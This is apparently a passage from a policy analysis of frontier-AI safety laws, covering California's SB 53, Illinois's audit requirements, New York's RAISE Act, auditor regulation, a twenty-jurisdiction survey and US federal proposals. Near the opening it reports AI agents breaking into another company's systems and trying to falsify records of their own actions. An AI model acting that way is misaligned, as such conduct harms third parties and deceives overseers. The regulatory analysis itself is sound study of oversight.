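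The fourth kind comes closest, because some of the agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. It excludes deception during tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but if OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, a regulator could argue that this exception doesn't apply. The regulator would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 is meant to generate evidence, but the public learned how the agents behaved because OpenAI published a report and let investigators in, neither of which the law required. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, and signing SB 53 instead. A duty to report near misses would probably have covered the breach, but the state would then need staff to sort the serious reports from the trivial ones.

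### Illinois's audits and New York's law

Illinois addressed the lack of verification in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its duty to publish a framework is worded almost identically to California's. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

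The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model. In the hacking example, the auditor would check that the developer ran the 50 tasks and applied its own limit of 20. The auditor could report full compliance without asking whether 20 was a sensible limit.

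Such an audit can go deeper in one way, because it covers the whole section of the law that contains the framework duty, including its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer says its model can't help with serious cyberattacks, a diligent auditor might want to check whether the tests support the claim. Developers must give auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, but it is less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself.

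Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as employers and vendors can in New York City. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it but can redact trade secrets. State officials also get a redacted copy, whereas the EU's AI Office receives developers' reports with almost no redactions.

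Illinois kept California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. If the Hugging Face breach didn't meet that definition, as California concluded, the shorter deadline wouldn't have applied to it.

New York's law on frontier models, the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that this law and California's generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose what they find. New York's law therefore does not require an outside test of the model or an outside audit of the company's compliance.

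### Rules for the auditors

Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028, and other states have started to regulate the profession. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

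Under SB 813, the organisations can assess models for safety and risk, which could include testing them, while AB 1405 concerns audits of compliance with state law. If the state defines "audit" loosely, a ban on unregistered audits could restrict academics and campaigners who probe a chatbot, since they might call their work an audit.

Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors and to recommend a law. It does not require anyone to test a model or audit a company.

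California may soon go much further. In November 2026, the Governor of California's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. If lawmakers adopt them, the state will set baseline standards, instead of leaving standards entirely to developers, and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

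### Twenty middle powers

Most other countries require less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026 in 20 "middle powers", which have no developer of frontier models but still influence how people use them. They include the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

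In 16 of the 20 jurisdictions, the paper found a total of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Only six are in binding law. Two of these, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, impose a duty on the model's developer. The paper is inconsistent about the Korean article, because according to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. A possible reason for the inconsistency is that the Korean duty falls on a broad class of "AI business operators", which includes companies that only use a model.

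Self-assessment is the most common form of evaluation, appearing in 90 of the provisions. Thirty allow or require evaluation by an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. Most provisions that call for safety testing specify no benchmark, threshold or condition for failure. They leave the method open but don't specify what the company has to show, so they fall well short of a flexible scrutiny requirement.

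These counts measure how much governments have written, and a long guidance document can add many provisions without binding anyone. The researchers also didn't study what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the share of binding provisions probably understates the pressure on companies in some countries.

The United Kingdom's arrangement is almost the reverse of the American one. Its AI Security Institute tests models itself and chooses its own methods, but it has no statutory mandate and depends on companies to submit their models.

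| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | The developer | The developer, then an auditor it hires | The institute |
| When | By release, and periodically for internal use | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | When a company agrees |
| Access for outsiders | None guaranteed | Materials needed for the audit | By agreement |
| What the public sees | The framework and summaries of results | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The institute's findings |
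| Who chooses the method | The developer | The developer for tests, the auditor for the audit | The institute |
| Must an outsider test the model? | No | No | No, but the institute does |

Of the three, only the body without legal powers regularly tests models from the outside. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but of these, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

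Australia requires scrutiny through its power as a customer. It had 25 evaluation provisions at the end of July 2026, 13 of them from the state of New South Wales, whose assessment framework is compulsory for government agencies. Agencies use the framework to check whether a system resists being shut down and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. Japan also requires suppliers of generative AI to the government to meet testing requirements, and checks again after a major model update. A buyer, like a drug regulator, can turn a product down without proving that it is dangerous. However, this protects only the buyer, because the developer can keep selling the same model to everyone else.

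Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create binding duties for developers, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in Congress would require audits of leading AI companies. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed the states' efforts to regulate advanced AI, though it also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. If Congress adopted only the state laws' provisions on these frameworks, it would leave out the audits that distinguish Illinois's law from California's.

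The state laws already allow federal rules to replace their own in some circumstances. California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but it applies only if the federal rules also require independent audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could still override both states' laws.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would demand more than existing state laws. It combines mandatory risk assessments with outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. California and Illinois currently have neither outside tests of the model nor a power to block training. Amodei heads a company that would have to follow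 these rules, so Congress would have to consider whether smaller competitors could afford them.

### Whether regulators can enforce an open duty

Premise 4 of the argument reconstructed from Gebru and colleagues' brief is that lawmakers can impose a duty that leaves the method open, and that regulators can enforce it. Several lawmakers have imposed such duties, but there is much less evidence that regulators can enforce them.

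The American laws also make enforcement look easier than it is, because checking whether a company kept its own promises is fairly simple, especially with an auditor's help. But premise 4 is useful to the public only if regulators can also enforce an adequate level of safety, and these laws let the developer define that level. Lawmakers could instead set the acceptable risk themselves and leave only the method open.

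The penalties are also small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example, safeguards against hacking cost a developer $20 million more than they saved. Even if an auditor were certain to notice they were missing, a single maximum fine would cost the developer less than installing them. Fines for several violations could add up, and a published audit could embarrass the company, but the law doesn't make the developer follow the auditor's recommendations.

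Most of the evidence on enforcement will arrive over the next two years:

- **By 1 January 2027:** California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services must also report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.
- **Early 2027:** Virginia's legislature may consider a bill to license auditors.
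- **During 2028:** Illinois's audits begin, and the first reports could appear.
- **By 1 January 2029:** Illinois must publish its own report on incidents and recommend any changes to the law.

California's first incident report will be hard to interpret unless the state also explains which cases it considered and rejected. The report could list no incidents for a period in which AI agents broke into another company's systems, because the best-known case fell below the threshold.

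Illinois's audits should reveal more. Its rules for frameworks are so close to California's that a developer will probably use one framework for both states. If an Illinois audit finds that a company ignored its framework, California's attorney general will have a specific reason to investigate. That would partly make up for the lack of routine checks in California's law, SB 53.

Audits that found no problems could reflect either good conduct or lenient auditors. Regulators could learn more by comparing companies' frameworks from before and after the first audits. Companies fixing their practices in response to criticism would support premise 4. If they instead rewrote their frameworks to promise less, the audits would have made the duty easier to enforce but less useful.
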